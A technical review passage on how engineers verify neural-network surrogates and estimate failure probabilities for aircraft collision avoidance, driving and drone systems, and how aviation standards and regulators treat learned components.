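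The researchers tested ten properties. The program proved that none of the 42 networks checked for one of these properties ever reports "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when a nearby aircraft approaches from the left. It found an input for which a network's advice was inconsistent with the table. Some searches ran out of time. The program used rounded arithmetic, so *Reluplex* leaves a strict guarantee of correctness to future work.

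These properties describe what engineers consider sensible behaviour, and the original tables don't always satisfy them. Boniol and colleagues checked the property about an aircraft approaching from the left on the five tables, one for each possible previous advisory, and found that it failed on two. So a network could satisfy the property and still be a poor copy of the table. Each property also concerns the advice at a single moment, so satisfying it doesn't establish that an encounter will end safely.

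### Following the whole encounter

To cover whole encounters, Julian and Kochenderfer combined the network with a model of how the aircraft move. They used VerticalCAS and a similar simplified system for turns, HorizontalCAS. Their method, *reachability analysis*, has three steps:

1. Divide the possible states into small cells.
2. For each cell, find every advisory that the network might give somewhere inside it. A tool called ReluVal does this by calculating how far the network's outputs can vary when the inputs stay within the cell.
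3. Starting from every cell in which an encounter could begin, calculate which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeat.

If the reachable cells never include a near mid-air collision, none can happen under the assumed motion. The calculation continues after the aircraft first come close horizontally, because they might then keep flying close together.

The method is deliberately pessimistic. If the network might give two different advisories in a cell, the program treats both as possible everywhere in that cell. Passing the check therefore proves safety, but a safe system may still fail if the cells are too large.

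| System | Assumption | Near mid-air collision ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Pilot's acceleration within 5 ft/s² of the expected value | Yes |
| VerticalCAS | Pilot's acceleration within 6 ft/s² | No |
| VerticalCAS | Exact acceleration, but a pilot delay of three seconds | Only after limiting reversals |
| HorizontalCAS | Exact turn rates, other aircraft slower | Yes |
| HorizontalCAS | Turn rates within 0.2° per second | Only after retraining |
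| HorizontalCAS | Both aircraft at the same speed | No |
| HorizontalCAS | Position errors of up to 5% of the distance | No |

The proofs depend on narrow assumptions. In the vertical tests, the other aircraft always stays level. In the horizontal tests, it flies at 185 feet per second, slower than the aircraft avoiding it, and hardly turns; at 0.2° per second, a 90-degree turn would take seven and a half minutes. The retrained networks also alert more often.

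The failed proofs also exposed a problem. If the pilot took three seconds to respond, they could still be following old advice when the network reversed it, and the network could then reverse it again. The proof held again once the network was limited to one reversal. Simulations in which pilots respond promptly could easily have missed this problem.

### Bounding the probability of a near mid-air collision

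Reachability analysis counts a system as unsafe even if the only route to a near mid-air collision is a one-in-a-billion sequence of accelerations. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead calculate an upper bound on the probability. For each cell c, the bound is

P(c) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ max P(c′)

The first maximum is over the advisories a that the network might give in the cell. Each pᵢ is the probability of one combination of accelerations, and the second maximum is over the cells c′ that combination could lead to. P is 1 for any cell that includes a near mid-air collision, and dynamic programming is used to compute P for the other cells.

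They applied this to VerticalCAS networks with less cooperative aircraft than in the reachability tests. The other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate up, accelerate down or do neither. The pilot responds one second late and each second has a 20% chance of accelerating against the advice. When the aircraft are 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most 6.05% from any starting state, and at most 4.73% if both aircraft start in level flight.

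The two maxima make the bound too high when cells are large. In a smaller test, with the other aircraft descending at 90 feet per second, the bound was initially 100%. Dividing the critical cells more finely lowered it to 2.68%. The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores, and Katz and colleagues expected more computing power to tighten the bound further.

For the plotted starting states, the bound stayed close to estimates from simulations of the same model. This suggests that much of the 6% comes from the unfavourable starting state and the unreliable pilot. The bound doesn't account for how often each starting state occurs, so it can't replace an average over real encounters.

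The pilot model is too optimistic in one respect. It draws the pilot's response independently each second, so the probability that the pilot accelerates against the advice for ten seconds in a row is only about one in ten million. But a pilot who follows a controller's instructions instead of the advice, as at Überlingen, may go against the advice for the whole encounter.

### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

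Another approach is to use the network but keep the table's entries wherever the two might disagree. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed this hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), verification tools compared the network with the table in 304,000 small boxes of states. The *safety net* stores the table's entries for every box in which the tools couldn't confirm agreement. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if the current state isn't there.

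This guarantees agreement with the table throughout each box, but the tests covered only one pair of speeds and one value of time to loss of vertical separation. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* later used ACAS Xu as an example of how to argue for certifying such a system.

Christensen and colleagues built open-source hybrids for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, and compared each network with its table at every grid point. The networks matched their tables at 99.65% of the points for HorizontalCAS and 97.77% for VerticalCAS, and the safety net corrects the rest. Between grid points, the system uses the advice for the nearest one.

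The hybrids take up about 5 MB for HorizontalCAS and 234 MB for VerticalCAS. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GB or more that the real ACAS X needs, but the simplified tables are much smaller than the real ones. A plain list of the best advisory in every state, at one byte each, would take about 2 MB for HorizontalCAS and 36 MB for VerticalCAS, less than the hybrid in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VerticalCAS hybrid to about 20 MB, but they warn that a full-scale version would be considerably larger.

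Boniol and colleagues convert each table into a *binary decision diagram* instead of a neural network. Such a diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that stores identical branches only once. The five tables take up 944 MB each, while the diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each and give the same advisory in every state. On four small onboard computers, a diagram took 3 to 7 microseconds on average to produce an answer, compared with 72 to 514 for a network.

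These diagrams remove much of the original reason for using a network, but they don't store the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores to combine its advice about several aircraft and to average over another aircraft's possible positions. A network that reproduces the scores still allows both. Christensen and colleagues trained their networks only to pick the best advisory, so their hybrids have the same limitation as the diagrams.

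In 2018, Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics unprecedented. Christensen and colleagues present their 2026 hybrids as a demonstration of the method, not as a system ready for certification.

### Surrogates that err on the safe side

No single advisory is always safe in a collision avoidance system, since a left turn that prevents a collision in one encounter can cause one in another. In some physics calculations, however, errors in one direction are safe. For example, if a surrogate overestimates a braking distance, the vehicle brakes too early, which delays it but doesn't cause a crash.

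Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, train networks that can never underestimate the original calculation. The method requires that the output never falls when an input rises. Suppose a car brakes at 7 m/s², so its braking distance is 28.6 m at 20 m/s and 31.5 m at 21 m/s. The engineer requires the network's estimate at 20 m/s to be at least 31.5 m. If the network's output also never falls as speed rises, its estimate is at least 31.5 m at every speed between 20 and 21 m/s, where the true distance is at most 31.5 m.

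With several inputs, the engineer divides the range of conditions into boxes. The network's estimate at the lowest corner of each box must be at least the true value at the highest corner. To keep the output from falling as any input rises, the engineer allows no negative weights and uses only units whose output rises with their input. Checking a finite number of corners then proves that the estimate is never below the true value anywhere in the range.

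Because of this guarantee, the network in the braking example overestimates the distance at 20 m/s by at least 2.9 m. Steps of 0.1 m/s would reduce this minimum to 0.3 m, but with six inputs, even halving every step multiplies the number of boxes by 64.

Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft simulation code with six inputs. In flight, the aircraft compares the output with a threshold to decide whether an action is safe. An overestimate may prevent a safe action, but it can't permit an unsafe one.

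| Network | Typical error | Test points not underestimated | Guarantee for every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| One-sided | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |

The guaranteed network's typical error is about 94 times that of the ordinary one, mostly because the boxes are large. The grid had 150,000 points, equivalent to only about seven values for each input, and the output differed by an average of 263 between opposite corners of a box. Gauffriau and colleagues considered the result acceptable for the application. The network contains about 17,000 numbers, so it is small enough to carry on board.

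The guarantee is relative to the simulation code, so if the code underestimates the real physical quantity, the network can too. The guarantee also assumes that the aircraft measures the inputs correctly and that not taking the action is safe.

Adding a fixed amount to an ordinary network's output is simpler and works even when the output sometimes falls as an input rises. In 2020, Ducoffe and colleagues used this approach to estimate braking distance, with a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than certainty. One way to get such a guarantee is to add the largest underestimate found on 3,000 new random inputs. By the 3/n rule, the shifted network then underestimates the original calculation for at most 0.1% of inputs, with 95% confidence.

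In the aircraft test, the network trained on raised values had no underestimates at 75,000 test points. By the same rule, it underestimates at most one input in 25,000. But the test points were spread evenly over the range of conditions, unlike real flights. If any remaining underestimates are concentrated in a common condition, such as landing at a particular weight and speed, they could occur far more often than that in flight. The one-sided network's guarantee doesn't depend on how often each condition occurs.

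## Estimating failure probability with surrogate models in simulation

A failure probability depends on where the system fails and on how often those conditions occur in operation. Engineers usually estimate it by running the finished system many times in a simulator. Moss and colleagues, whose Bayesian safety validation fits a surrogate to the results of such runs, distinguish three tasks:

- *Falsification* is the search for any input that makes the system fail.
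- *Most-likely failure analysis* is the search for the failure that is likeliest to occur in operation.
- *Failure probability estimation* is the calculation of how often the system will fail overall.

For the car passing the parked van, the easiest failure to find might be a child sprinting out at night in thick fog. The most likely failure might be an adult stepping out in low sun, and engineers would probably want to fix that one first. The failure probability covers every failure, including any that nobody has found, so estimating it correctly is harder than finding a single failure or identifying the most likely one.

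### Importance sampling

Suppose a child runs out from behind the van on one pass in 10,000, and the car hits the child in a tenth of those cases. The collision probability is 1 in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would almost certainly contain no collision. *Importance sampling* draws the dangerous cases more often than they occur and gives each of them less weight to compensate:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

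Here xᵢ is the set of conditions in run i, and f is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The operating distribution p gives the assumed frequency of each condition in real driving, and q gives its frequency in the test.

If the tester makes a child run out in half of the 1,000 simulations, each of those runs gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of them end in a collision, so the estimated collision probability is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The typical error of this estimate is about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million runs to be as accurate.

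The simulations measure only how often the car hits a child who runs out. The one-in-10,000 chance that a child runs out on a given pass has to come from another source. If the chance is one in 1,000 outside a school, the collision probability there is ten times as high, and running more simulations wouldn't reveal it.

Importance sampling can also give badly wrong estimates if the tester overlooks a type of failure. Suppose the car also hits any cyclist who falls into its path, which happens on one pass in 50,000. The true collision probability is then about 3 in 100,000. In 99 tests out of 100, no cyclist would fall in any of the 1,000 runs, and the estimate would still be about 1 in 100,000. In the remaining test it would be about 1 in 500, because a run without a child has a weight of 2. Almost every individual estimate is therefore wrong, even though the average over many tests is correct.

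The ideal test would sample only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in operation. That requires knowing where the failures are. The tester doesn't know this in advance but can use a surrogate to estimate it roughly.

### Choosing each test with a surrogate

Bayesian safety validation uses a *Gaussian process* as its surrogate, which gives a prediction and a standard deviation for any untested input. Nearby inputs get similar predictions, and the standard deviation grows with distance from tested inputs. Each run produces only a pass or a fail, so the method uses an S-shaped curve to keep every prediction between 0 (pass) and 1 (fail). It counts a prediction of 0.5 or more as a failure.

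In each round, the program chooses three new tests, one by each of these rules:

1. **Explore.** Test the input where the standard deviation is largest.
2. **Refine the boundary.** Test where the prediction f̂ is close to 0.5, by looking for the largest value of f̂(1 − f̂) plus a tenth of the standard deviation.
3. **Sample the failures.** Draw a random input from the operating distribution, keeping only inputs that the surrogate predicts will fail, with a small allowance for its uncertainty.

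The first two rules initially favour conditions that are common in operation. This preference fades over the rounds, so the program eventually tests rare conditions too. After each round, it runs the three tests in the simulator and refits the surrogate to all the results.

For a system with two inputs, the program finally lays a 500 × 500 grid over the input space. It estimates the failure probability by summing the operating frequency p over the points where the surrogate predicts a failure, then dividing by the sum of p over all points. Evaluating the surrogate 250,000 times takes little computation.

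Moss and colleagues tried the method on three artificial problems with known failure probabilities. After 999 tests, its error was between 0.1% and 0.7% of the true probability. When the same surrogate was fitted to tests chosen uniformly at random, the error was between 5% and 26%.

They also tested the rules separately, on a problem with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 tests. All three rules together gave an error of 3.6%, and exploration alone did nearly as well, at 4.4%. Boundary refinement alone gave an error of 94%, because without exploration it can keep refining the edge of one failure region and never find the other.

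### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues then applied the method to a neural network designed to help an aircraft land itself by finding the runway in a camera image. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the images. The two inputs were the approach angle, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway.

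In 999 simulator runs, the method found 571 failures and estimated a failure probability of 0.58%. Because the method was searching for failures, the 57% of runs that failed is not an estimate of the failure rate in operation. Ordinary sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of runs, which would be far less useful to an engineer who wants to know where the network fails.

The advantage is less clear for the probability. Six failures in 999 ordinary runs would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 1.3%, whatever the shape of the failure regions. The surrogate's estimate of 0.58%, which has no such interval, is calculated from its predictions at the grid points, and the 999 real results affect it only through the fit. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs, but it could also settle on a wrong value if the tests all missed a failure region.

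The estimate also depends heavily on the operating distribution. Moss and colleagues assumed that the approach angle follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. In a simplified case where the network fails at every angle above 4.26 degrees and at no others, the failure probability would be about 0.6%. It would fall to 0.08% with a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees and rise to 1.8% with one of 0.6 degrees. Moss and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend learning the distribution from recorded flights.

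The 0.58% also applies to a single image taken at a random point in the approach. A landing involves many images, and the network may miss the runway in several in a row. One miss may be harmless even if ten in a row are dangerous, so the probability of a dangerous landing could be much lower or higher than 0.58%.

The inputs did not include weather, time of day, roll angle or the choice of airport. Moss and colleagues suggest adding them, but a grid with 500 values for each of six inputs would have about 16 quadrillion points, so the final calculation would have to change.

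The simulated camera images may also differ from what a real camera would see. To check this, Moss and colleagues propose flying a representative set of the tested conditions that are safe to fly and comparing the network's real outputs with the simulated ones. This could expose a large error, such as a network that recognises simulated runways but not real ones, but it would not confirm the estimated failure probability of 0.58%. Even if 300 flights drawn from the operating distribution all matched the simulator, the 3/n rule would still allow a mismatch in up to 1% of conditions, which is more than 0.58%. The conditions that are too dangerous to fly would also remain unchecked.

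### Limiting the surrogate's error

One remedy is to use the surrogate to choose the tests but calculate the probability from the real results. Moss and colleagues do this for systems that may pass or fail on the same input. They give each result an importance-sampling weight, so a poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it in the long run. Calculating the weights requires knowing the probability of choosing each test, so the first two rules have to draw inputs at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. On a version of the localisation task from the ConstrainedZero tests, about 9% of the runs chosen this way failed, compared with 0.041% of ordinary runs.

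In *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*, Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) run extra simulations where the surrogate's error matters most. Their method needs a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the distance left in front of the car when it stops. A half-metre error is harmless if the predicted distance is 10 m, but it can hide a collision if the prediction is 0.3 m.

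The method first fits a polynomial to a few simulations spread over all conditions. It then runs more simulations in a *buffer zone*, where the predicted distance is close to zero. It fits a second polynomial to those results and uses it instead of the first inside the zone. The method can repeat this with a new zone before it counts the predicted failures among a million random conditions. A 2010 method ran the full simulation for every sampled condition in the zone, which avoids the second polynomial's error but takes more computation.

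The buffer zone must be wide enough to contain the true boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. Suppose it includes predictions within 0.5 m of zero, but the first polynomial is sometimes wrong by 0.9 m. A run with a predicted distance of 0.7 m and a true distance of −0.2 m is a collision, yet the method counts it as safe and never simulates it. Gaymann and colleagues got biased estimates of this kind in their test cases when the first zone was too narrow.

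Another approach is to bound the surrogate's error statistically. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) defines a surrogate whose error stays below a stated size with a stated probability. Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, combine such a bound with formal verification:

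1. They run LAV, a research driving system, in the CARLA simulator, varying the weather and the speeds and distances of other road users.
2. They train a network to predict the smallest distance between the car and the other road user during a run.
3. They find the network's largest error, λ, on a random sample of runs. By the scenario approach, about 1,600 runs give 99.9% confidence that the error exceeds λ for at most 1% of parameter values.
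4. A verification tool checks whether the predicted distance minus λ is at least 0.1 m for every combination of parameters.

If the check succeeds, LAV keeps at least 0.1 m away for 99% or more of the parameter values, with 99.9% confidence. It succeeded in three of ten cases. A failed check doesn't mean the car would crash. In one emergency-braking case, the check failed at a point where the network predicted a distance of 5.5 m, because λ was 6.9 m.

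A new set of 688 random runs with no failures would support the same claim without a surrogate. The surrogate is more useful when the system sometimes fails, because it shows where the failures occur. For example, in a scenario where another car cuts in, the surrogate predicted more danger when that car was slow and close.

Before fitting their final networks, Li and colleagues also discarded runs in which LAV stopped in the middle of the road for no reason. This happened in 1 of 3,000 runs in one scenario and 26 of 3,000 in another. The guarantee therefore does not cover this known fault, which keeps the car away from the road user in front but exposes it to traffic behind.

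These methods measure the surrogate's error against the simulator. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) also allows for a gap between the simulator and reality. Its method trains a network to predict whole trajectories, calculates the region the predicted trajectories can reach, and widens that region using robust conformal prediction. The real vehicle then stays inside the region with the required probability, provided the real and simulated trajectory distributions differ by no more than a limit the engineer must choose in advance.

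Hashemi and colleagues' method needs fewer simulation runs than an earlier version, which divided the permitted failure probability among all state variables at every time step. With six variables and 50 steps, a 5% limit splits into 300 shares of about 0.017%, and calibration takes at least 5,999 runs. The newer method instead uses the largest scaled error over the whole trajectory, so a 5% limit takes as few as 19 runs if the simulator matches reality.

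### Faster tests of vehicles and drones

In *GAS*, Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) simulate a farm vehicle that steers itself between rows of crops. Producing and processing the camera images takes more than 99% of the simulation's running time. They measure the vision network's errors at 121 combinations of position and heading, and fit a formula for the errors' mean and spread. They then replace each complete step of seeing, steering and moving with a 70-term polynomial.

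The full simulation of 1,000 runs took 19.5 hours. The surrogate took 8.5 hours, nearly all of it spent collecting training data. At 99 of 100 time steps, a statistical test found no significant difference between the two estimates of the probability of staying safe, although with 1,000 runs the test could miss a difference of one or two percentage points. Across five scenarios with farm vehicles, cars and aircraft, the surrogates were 3.7 times faster on average and matched the original at 97% or more of the time steps.

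The farm surrogate samples a new vision error every tenth of a second, so it leaves out errors that persist, such as those low sun might cause along a whole row.

In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, Sayom and Garcia (2025) simplify a drone's software by hand. They study a known type of bug that stops an emergency parachute from opening outside a set range of altitudes, even when the battery is almost empty. Their surrogate keeps only altitude, battery level and the two flight modes that matter for the parachute. A run takes less than half a second, compared with 24.7 seconds in the full simulation. The parachute failed to open in 80 of 200 runs before they fixed the bug, and in none of 200 afterward.

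The surrogate includes the faulty rule because Sayom and Garcia knew which parts of the software to keep. A bug in a part they left out would never appear in the surrogate. They tested one bug on one platform and describe the work as a demonstration of the method.

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, search for unknown problems in PX4-Avoidance, software that steers drones around obstacles. They look for placements of two boxes that lead the drone to fly within 1.5 m of one of them. A network trained on random simulations predicts how close the drone will come to the boxes in each arrangement, and the full simulator then checks the most promising arrangements.

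About 10% of the random simulations (265 of 2,716) brought the drone within 1.5 m, compared with 42% of those the network helped to choose (375 of 900). Finding 375 such cases at the random rate would take about 3,840 simulations, only slightly more than the 3,616 used with the network, including its training and validation data. Most of the saving would therefore come from reusing the network on further flights.

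Shrinah and colleagues designed the network for such reuse. They trained it on one straight flight and rotated and shifted other flights to match. Its typical error was 0.5 m on validation data from the original flight, but between 0.7 and 1.5 m on three new missions. The error was largest on the missions that cross the obstacle area two or three times, which the training flight never did. The search may also contribute to the error, since it tends to select arrangements for which the network predicts a small distance. These errors do little harm here because they waste simulations but don't change any drone's behaviour.

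The obstacle arrangements were more varied than those of competing methods, but the flight paths were less varied than those of most competing methods. The 375 cases may therefore expose only a few different weaknesses. The 42% isn't a failure probability, because nobody has specified how often real drones meet such obstacles.

### Traffic trained to provoke failures

A drive through traffic involves hundreds of decisions by other road users, too many for a grid or a Gaussian process. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., *Nature*, 2023) trains the surrounding vehicles to provoke failures. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and provide little for a program to learn from, so the method removes them from the training data and joins the dangerous ones together, hence "dense" in the name. The surrounding vehicles then drive normally most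 of the time and take risks only at critical moments.

This restraint matters for importance sampling because a run's weight is the product of p/q over all its decisions. Suppose the test doubles the probability of an aggressive choice at ten decisions, and the other driver is aggressive every time. The run's weight is then 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. If the test changed the probabilities at hundreds of decisions, a few runs could carry almost all the weight, and the estimate would be unreliable.

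In 2025, Feng published a follow-up on adapting the test traffic, also with dense reinforcement learning. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a generative model to produce sequences of sensing errors that lead to collisions. It scores the model on the share of runs that fail, how well the failures match the common types, and how much of the full range of failures they cover. A model that kept producing the same crash would score 100% on the first measure and badly on the last. The last two measures require a set of known failures for comparison, which is hard to obtain for a system that rarely fails.

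### Learned simulators of the road

A conventional simulator uses equations and rules written by engineers. A *world model* is instead a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen next, often as video, given what the car does. When engineers use one to test a planner, it serves as a surrogate for real driving.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that recordings mostly show what human drivers chose to do. A planner under test may do something those drivers rarely did, such as cutting sharply in front of a lorry. The world model will still produce a video of the result, but the video will be based on little data, and there will be no recording to check it against.

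One study tested two driving world models, Vista and Epona, on 400 recorded scenes. It commanded a manoeuvre in each scene, such as a left curve, and used another network to infer what the car had done from the generated video.

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Carried out the commanded type of manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
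| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Ended within 3 m of the commanded end point | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested period with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced slightly more realistic video but followed commands less well. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) lists a benchmark that similarly showed that visual quality isn't the same as success at a task. Both models matched the type of manoeuvre more often than the 12.5% expected from random guessing, so they do respond to commands. But both responded poorly to commands to start or stop, and a test of whether a car brakes for a child depends on stopping. The 1.6-second period is also too short to simulate the three-second merge in the earlier example.

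The network used to evaluate the videos has an average error of 0.77 m even on real recordings, so some of the measured distance is due to its own error. Two models are also too few to show how common this mismatch between realism and control is.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for world models. The first requires only that the video look realistic. The second requires the simulated world to respond to the car's actions. The third requires developers to state the conditions and the length of time for which the model is accurate, and the model must reject inputs outside those limits. The fourth requires a way to tell the simulator's errors from those of the tested system, and the fifth requires a measured match between simulated and real outcomes. The world models Vista and Epona reach the second level. The paper's example of a measured match comes from robots that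 handle objects, not from driving.

Other road users in a learned simulator may also react unrealistically. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) finds that existing traffic models are biased towards scenes in which the model controls every vehicle, including the one under test. In a real test, a separate planner controls that vehicle. A simulated driver might make room for a merge because the model predicts that the merging car will behave as it did in the recordings. A planner trained in this simulator may have learned to rely on other drivers making room.

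World models can generate many failures, but *WM-Cov* (2026) warns that these may include duplicates, impossible movements and scenes that contradict the map. It counts a run as evidence only after checking that the simulator produced the requested situation, that the run is valid, and that it adds something to the earlier tests. To estimate a failure probability from valid failures, the tester also needs to know how much more often they occur in the simulator than on the road.

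Some evidence suggests that simulation can rank driving systems correctly. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) trained several driving policies in CARLA, a conventional simulator, and adapted them to the sensors and controls of a real car. The policy that did best in simulation also did best on a full-scale vehicle. But even the best policy completed only 8 of 30 simulated runs after the adaptation, so these systems were far from finished. A correct ranking is also weak evidence that the estimated failure probabilities are accurate, because a simulator that made every type of failure ten times too rare would still rank the safest system first.

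*Fail2Drive* (2026) tested seven recent driving models on unfamiliar situations in the CARLA simulator and found widespread overfitting. It argues that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. The claim that it is necessary is debatable, since a model trained on real images might fail in CARLA only because the graphics look unfamiliar.

Real collisions are usually too rare for engineers to check a simulated collision probability closely. If a simulator predicts one collision in 100,000 passes of a parked van, engineers should expect three in 300,000 real passes. At two vans a mile, that takes 150,000 miles of driving. Even then, three collisions would be consistent with a true probability of half or double the prediction. Engineers can check more common measurements with far less driving, such as how far away the car first detects a pedestrian and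 how soon it brakes. If the simulator gets these wrong, its collision estimate is probably wrong too, but even a simulator that gets them right in ordinary encounters may be wrong about the unusual ones that end in a collision.

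## What safety standards and regulators ask for

Regulators' requirements for a surrogate model depend on how it is used. A network that issues climb instructions to pilots is part of the aircraft, so it has to meet the same standards as the aircraft's other software. For a network used only on the ground to help engineers choose test cases, checking its output may be enough. A manufacturer that uses a surrogate's predictions as evidence of safety has to show that they match reality closely enough.

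Aviation rules set numerical limits on dangerous failures of aircraft systems, but not on software errors. Driving rules rarely set numerical limits and instead ask for a reasoned argument that the vehicle is safe.

### Severity classes and their probability limits

Aircraft engineers start by listing *failure conditions*, such as "the display shows the wrong altitude", and rating how severe each would be. For airliners, US and European guidance sets a maximum average probability for each severity class. SAE's guideline ARP4761A describes the methods of analysis. The software standard DO-178C has a level for each severity class.

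| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much higher crew workload, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly higher crew workload | 1 in 1,000, as a guide | D |
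| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately. It is separate from the target level of safety that airspace designers use to set the distance between aircraft.

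Engineers can't test a part for long enough to confirm such a low rate, so they combine independent parts. If each of two independent altitude sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers use a *fault tree* to do this arithmetic for the whole system. The rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Small aircraft have looser limits. For the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, US guidance has allowed a catastrophic failure condition a probability of one in a million per flight hour.

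### Why software gets a level instead of a failure rate

Multiplying the two sensors' failure rates works because hardware fails at random and the sensors fail independently. Software doesn't wear out, but a program that mishandles a certain combination of inputs will do so every time that combination occurs, and a second copy given the same inputs will make the same mistake at the same time.

A failure rate for software is also hard to establish. By the 3/n rule, a program would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer, to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

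DO-178C sets objectives for how developers write and check software. Level A has 71 objectives, level B has 69, level C has 62 and level D has 26. The objectives include tracing every piece of code to a written requirement. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's result by itself. Meeting the level A objectives doesn't justify entering a software failure rate of one in a billion in the fault tree.

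Neural networks fit these rules badly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can run all of a network's code, because the network performs the same calculations on every input. Full code coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the network's answers are right. Nor can anyone trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "never advise a descent towards the other aircraft".

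### Neural networks on board aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by writing general guidance before approving particular products. Its central idea is *learning assurance*, which applies the discipline of DO-178C to data and training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a developer has to show that:

- the data cover the conditions in which the system will operate;
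- the network meets its performance targets on separate test data;
- there is a measurable limit on how much worse it may do on new inputs;
- moving the network from the training computer to the aircraft doesn't degrade it.

The last requirement matters for a network that approximates a collision avoidance table, because rounding the network's weights to save memory could change which of two closely scored advisories scores higher.

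EASA will at first accept only neural networks trained on fixed data before the flight, and only at assurance level C or below. If a safety assessment rated a wrong climb advisory as hazardous, the software would need level B, so a neural network couldn't give the advice. EASA doesn't lower a network's level just because it is part of a larger system, so adding a safety net of table entries wouldn't automatically solve this. The binary decision diagrams that Boniol and colleagues built from the ACAS Xu tables involve no learning, so these restrictions wouldn't apply to them.

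The FAA has started with individual projects, one of which involves a surrogate model. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, had a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and replaced it with a small neural network. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, the software needed only level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed to a way of showing compliance. This is a useful precedent for low-risk surrogates, but it doesn't settle what the FAA would want from a network whose errors could injure someone.

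A joint committee of SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE is writing a standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Like EASA's policy, the 2025 draft was limited to networks trained on fixed data and to level C or below. The committee was aiming for June 2026, according to the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31.

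EASA's binding rules are unfinished too. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says the proposal covers systems that assist or work with people and are built with supervised or unsupervised learning. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal, applying the framework to each area of aviation, was also still to come.

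Planners that learn by trial and error are further from approval. ConstrainedZero, which trains its network on its own simulated episodes, would probably count as reinforcement learning, which neither NPA 2025-07 nor the draft ED-324 covers. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a person may be remote or absent. The concept paper is non-binding guidance, and the comment period for the new issue ended on August 12. EUROCAE's study of what ED-324 would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

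### Should a learned component have a failure probability?

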